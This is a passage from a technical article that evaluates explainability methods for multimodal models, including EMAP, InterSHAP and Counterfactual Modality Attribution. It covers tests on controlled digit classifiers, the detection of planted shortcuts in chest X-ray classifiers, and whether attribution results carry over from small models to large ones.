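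| Can moving the blue circle change the answer? | Yes | No |
| Does adding a red square outside the named region change the answer? | No | Yes |

Only the first row concerns the total amount of interaction. Pair scores could help with the second row, since the word "left" should interact with the shapes in the relational model but not in the shortcut model. A single interaction score for the whole input can't show whether "left" interacts with the shapes.

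### Should interaction rise with the number of relations?

Belsare and colleagues also require a good interaction score to rise with depth in the relational model and to stay constant in the shortcut model. Both EMAP and InterSHAP, which reports the interaction between modalities as a share of the model's behaviour, failed this check. On mixed counting questions, their scores fell as the number of anchors increased from one to three:

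| Score | One anchor | Three anchors |
|---|---|---|
| EMAP | 0.821 | 0.673 |
| InterSHAP | 0.921 | 0.629 |

The requirement is an assumption, and there is little reason to accept it for scores that are shares of a total. Interaction can already account for the whole total on a simple counting question, as in the table of red squares and blue circles, so adding a spatial relation can't increase its share. Also, once the question is fixed, whether a square is left of a circle depends on an interaction between two parts of the same image, while these scores measure interaction between modalities.

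The scores may fall because the answer becomes easier to guess from the text alone. Each extra condition rules out more shapes, so large counts become rarer. Belsare and colleagues report that "1" is the most common answer to mixed counting questions with three anchors on sparse grids, at 37.2%. Suppose the correct answer is "1", and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 with no input or with only the image, and 1 with both inputs. If the text alone raises the probability to 0.2, the text's own effect is 0.1 and the interaction is 0.8, which is 89% of the total. If the text alone raises it to 0.37, the interaction share is 70%, though the model's spatial reasoning could be the same in both cases. Reporting the model's output from the text alone at each depth would show whether this explains the fall.

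These questions cause another problem for EMAP. When it pairs a question with a different grid, that grid may contain no blue circle, which makes "left of the blue circle" meaningless. This happens more often when a question has more anchors, so the scores at depth 3 depend more on how the model responds to impossible questions, which could raise or lower them.

### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

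*Which Modality Decides?* tests explainers on simpler grey-box models, where the known fact is which modality the model uses. It also proposes an explainer of its own, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which replaces masks with realistic edits. The method has three steps:

1. Two diffusion models, which generate images and text by gradually removing noise, propose edits to the input. The search favours edits that lower the classifier's confidence in its original answer, and it accepts an edited pair if the answer changes and stays changed when the image is slightly reconstructed.
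2. The classifier runs on the original pair, the edited pair and the two mixtures of original and edited inputs. The output is the log-odds of the original answer against all the others.
3. These four values give the Harsanyi dividends of the image, the text and their interaction, with the edited pair in place of the fully masked input. If the search keeps several edited pairs, CMA averages over them.

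Suppose the log-odds are 3 for the original pair, 2.5 with only the text edited, −1 with only the image edited and −2 with both edited. The image gets 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5, the text gets −1 − (−2) = 1 and the interaction gets 3 − 2.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5. These sum to 5, the difference between the original pair and the pair with both edited. The sum is exact by construction, even when the search finds no edit that changes the answer, so it isn't evidence that the edits were good.

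The choice of edit can also hide synergy, because the search doesn't have to change both modalities. In the AND model, editing the text alone is enough to change the answer. If the search stops there, the image is unchanged, so the text gets a score of 1 while the image and the interaction get 0. Editing only the image would instead give the image a score of 1 and the other two 0. This can't happen in the OR model, because the answer changes only when both inputs do, and CMA returns the familiar scores of 1 for the text, 1 for the image and −1 for the interaction.

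For the controlled test, the researchers paired images of coloured handwritten digits with text records containing an independent number. They built two classifiers on Gemma-3-4B, a model that reads images and text, and trained one to report the number in the image and the other the number in the text. For 100 inputs per classifier, each explainer had to identify which modality the classifier used.

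| Explainer | Correct, image classifier | Correct, text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| CMA | 100% | 100% |

(The July 2026 abstract of *Which Modality Decides?* gave CMA's accuracy as 98% on controlled cases. The revised version reports 100%.)

The test is useful because it has two classifiers, one that uses the image and one that uses the text. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, does very well on the image classifier, but it also gives the image 77% of the credit on the text classifier. MM-SHAP has the opposite bias and gives the text 55% of the credit on the image classifier. An evaluation with only one of these classifiers would have favored a method that assigns most of the credit to the same modality regardless of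 the model.

A perfect score shows only that an explainer can tell a used modality from an unused one, not that it can tell AND from OR. Both classifiers resemble the Text-only toy model, apart from which input they use, and even the simplest scoring methods give the right answer for that model. The researchers also trained a third classifier to report both numbers, but no single modality is the correct answer for it.

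The models' reasoning is also known only approximately. For the image classifier, CMA gives 87.7% of the credit to the image, 4.9% to the text and 7.3% to the interaction. If the classifier ignored the text completely, swapping texts would not change its log-odds, and the text and interaction shares would be exactly zero. The text must therefore have some influence, even if it rarely changes the answer. InterSHAP, which uses a different baseline, also assigns about 9% outside the image. An explainer that gave the image 100% would be slightly less faithful, although it would look more accurate in this test.

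### Finding planted shortcuts

The researchers also planted shortcuts that affected only some inputs. For example, they trained a classifier to label chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal, and put a hospital's mark on the image in 6% of the studies as a sign of "abnormal". When the mark contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed the mark 97% of the time. CMA gave the image 18.8% of the credit on studies without the shortcut and 77.7% on studies where the classifier followed it.

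To find such cases, CMA compares an input's three signed scores with those of a reference population and flags inputs that look unusual. At a 10% threshold, it flagged every image-shortcut case, 73.8% of text-shortcut cases, and no inputs without a shortcut. These results are encouraging, but the samples were very small. Each group had only 15 inputs for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, before the researchers excluded cases where the classifier hadn't followed the shortcut.

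InterSHAP separated shortcut cases from the rest almost as well as CMA, scoring 0.985 against 0.987 on the digits, and both scored 1.000 on the X-rays (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sophisticated baseline therefore made little difference here. The edits were more useful for showing where the shortcut was. On the X-rays, the overlap between the edited region and the hospital mark was 0.84, compared with 0.15 for the best other method. Removing the mark changed the answer from "abnormal" to "normal", so a reviewer could see the cause directly. Each explanation takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, which is acceptable for an audit but not for routine use.

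This procedure would probably miss the shortcut in GridVQA-X. It flags a shortcut only if the shortcut is unusual, and the reference populations contained only four examples of each one. The GridVQA-X model can use its shortcut on every input in its own data, so its scores would look normal. They would also show an interaction between image and text, as would the relational model's scores.

### From small models to large ones

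Success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on a large one. Jumelet and Zuidema tested this on text-only models, with explainers that score pairs of inputs. They trained tiny networks to recognize correctly nested brackets, such as "([])", until the networks made no mistakes. A good explainer should find a strong interaction between each opening bracket and its partner. They then applied the same explainers to RoBERTa, a much larger language model, which they trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and checked for strong interactions between grammatically linked words. An explainer gets 1 if it always ranks the expected partner highest and about 0.5 if it ranks at random.

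| Explainer | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, sampled baseline | RoBERTa, zero baseline | RoBERTa, sampled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both inputs | 0.684 | 0.938 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 0.923 | 0.746 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.952 | 0.741 | 0.658 |

On brackets, replacing missing symbols with samples from the training data worked far better than replacing them with zeros. On RoBERTa, zeros worked better for all three explainers, and one of the best combinations for brackets did no better than chance, so choosing a baseline by testing on the small networks would have led to the wrong choice for the large model.

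Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem", but they don't claim that small models are useless. RoBERTa may rely on grammatical links less than they expected, in which case a low score could be faithful. Nobody knows which attributions are correct for RoBERTa, which is why researchers test explainers on small models.

The same difficulty affects CMA's test on a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, because the true division of credit is unknown. On 47 dermatology cases, the text's average share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. This increase is plausible, since longer descriptions contain more information, but the shares themselves can't be checked.

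Large models may also use different strategies for different questions. In GridVQA-X, Qwen3-VL-30B correctly answered 70% of the simplest counting questions on sparse grids, but only 28% of the mixed questions with two anchors. The relational model got 100% on both. A general model could use spatial relations on some questions, match colours and shapes on others and guess on the rest. An explainer that can distinguish between two models that each use one strategy may still fail to identify which strategy a general model used on a particular question.

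An explainer's failures on small models are often more useful than its successes. If it credits the image in a classifier that reads only the text, an auditor has little reason to trust it on a harder case, unless a different baseline or implementation fixes the problem. To test explainers on models closer to those in use, researchers can plant a known shortcut in a large model and confirm that the model follows it on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The classifiers built on Gemma-3-4B are a step in this direction, although they choose from a fixed list of labels and do not generate text.
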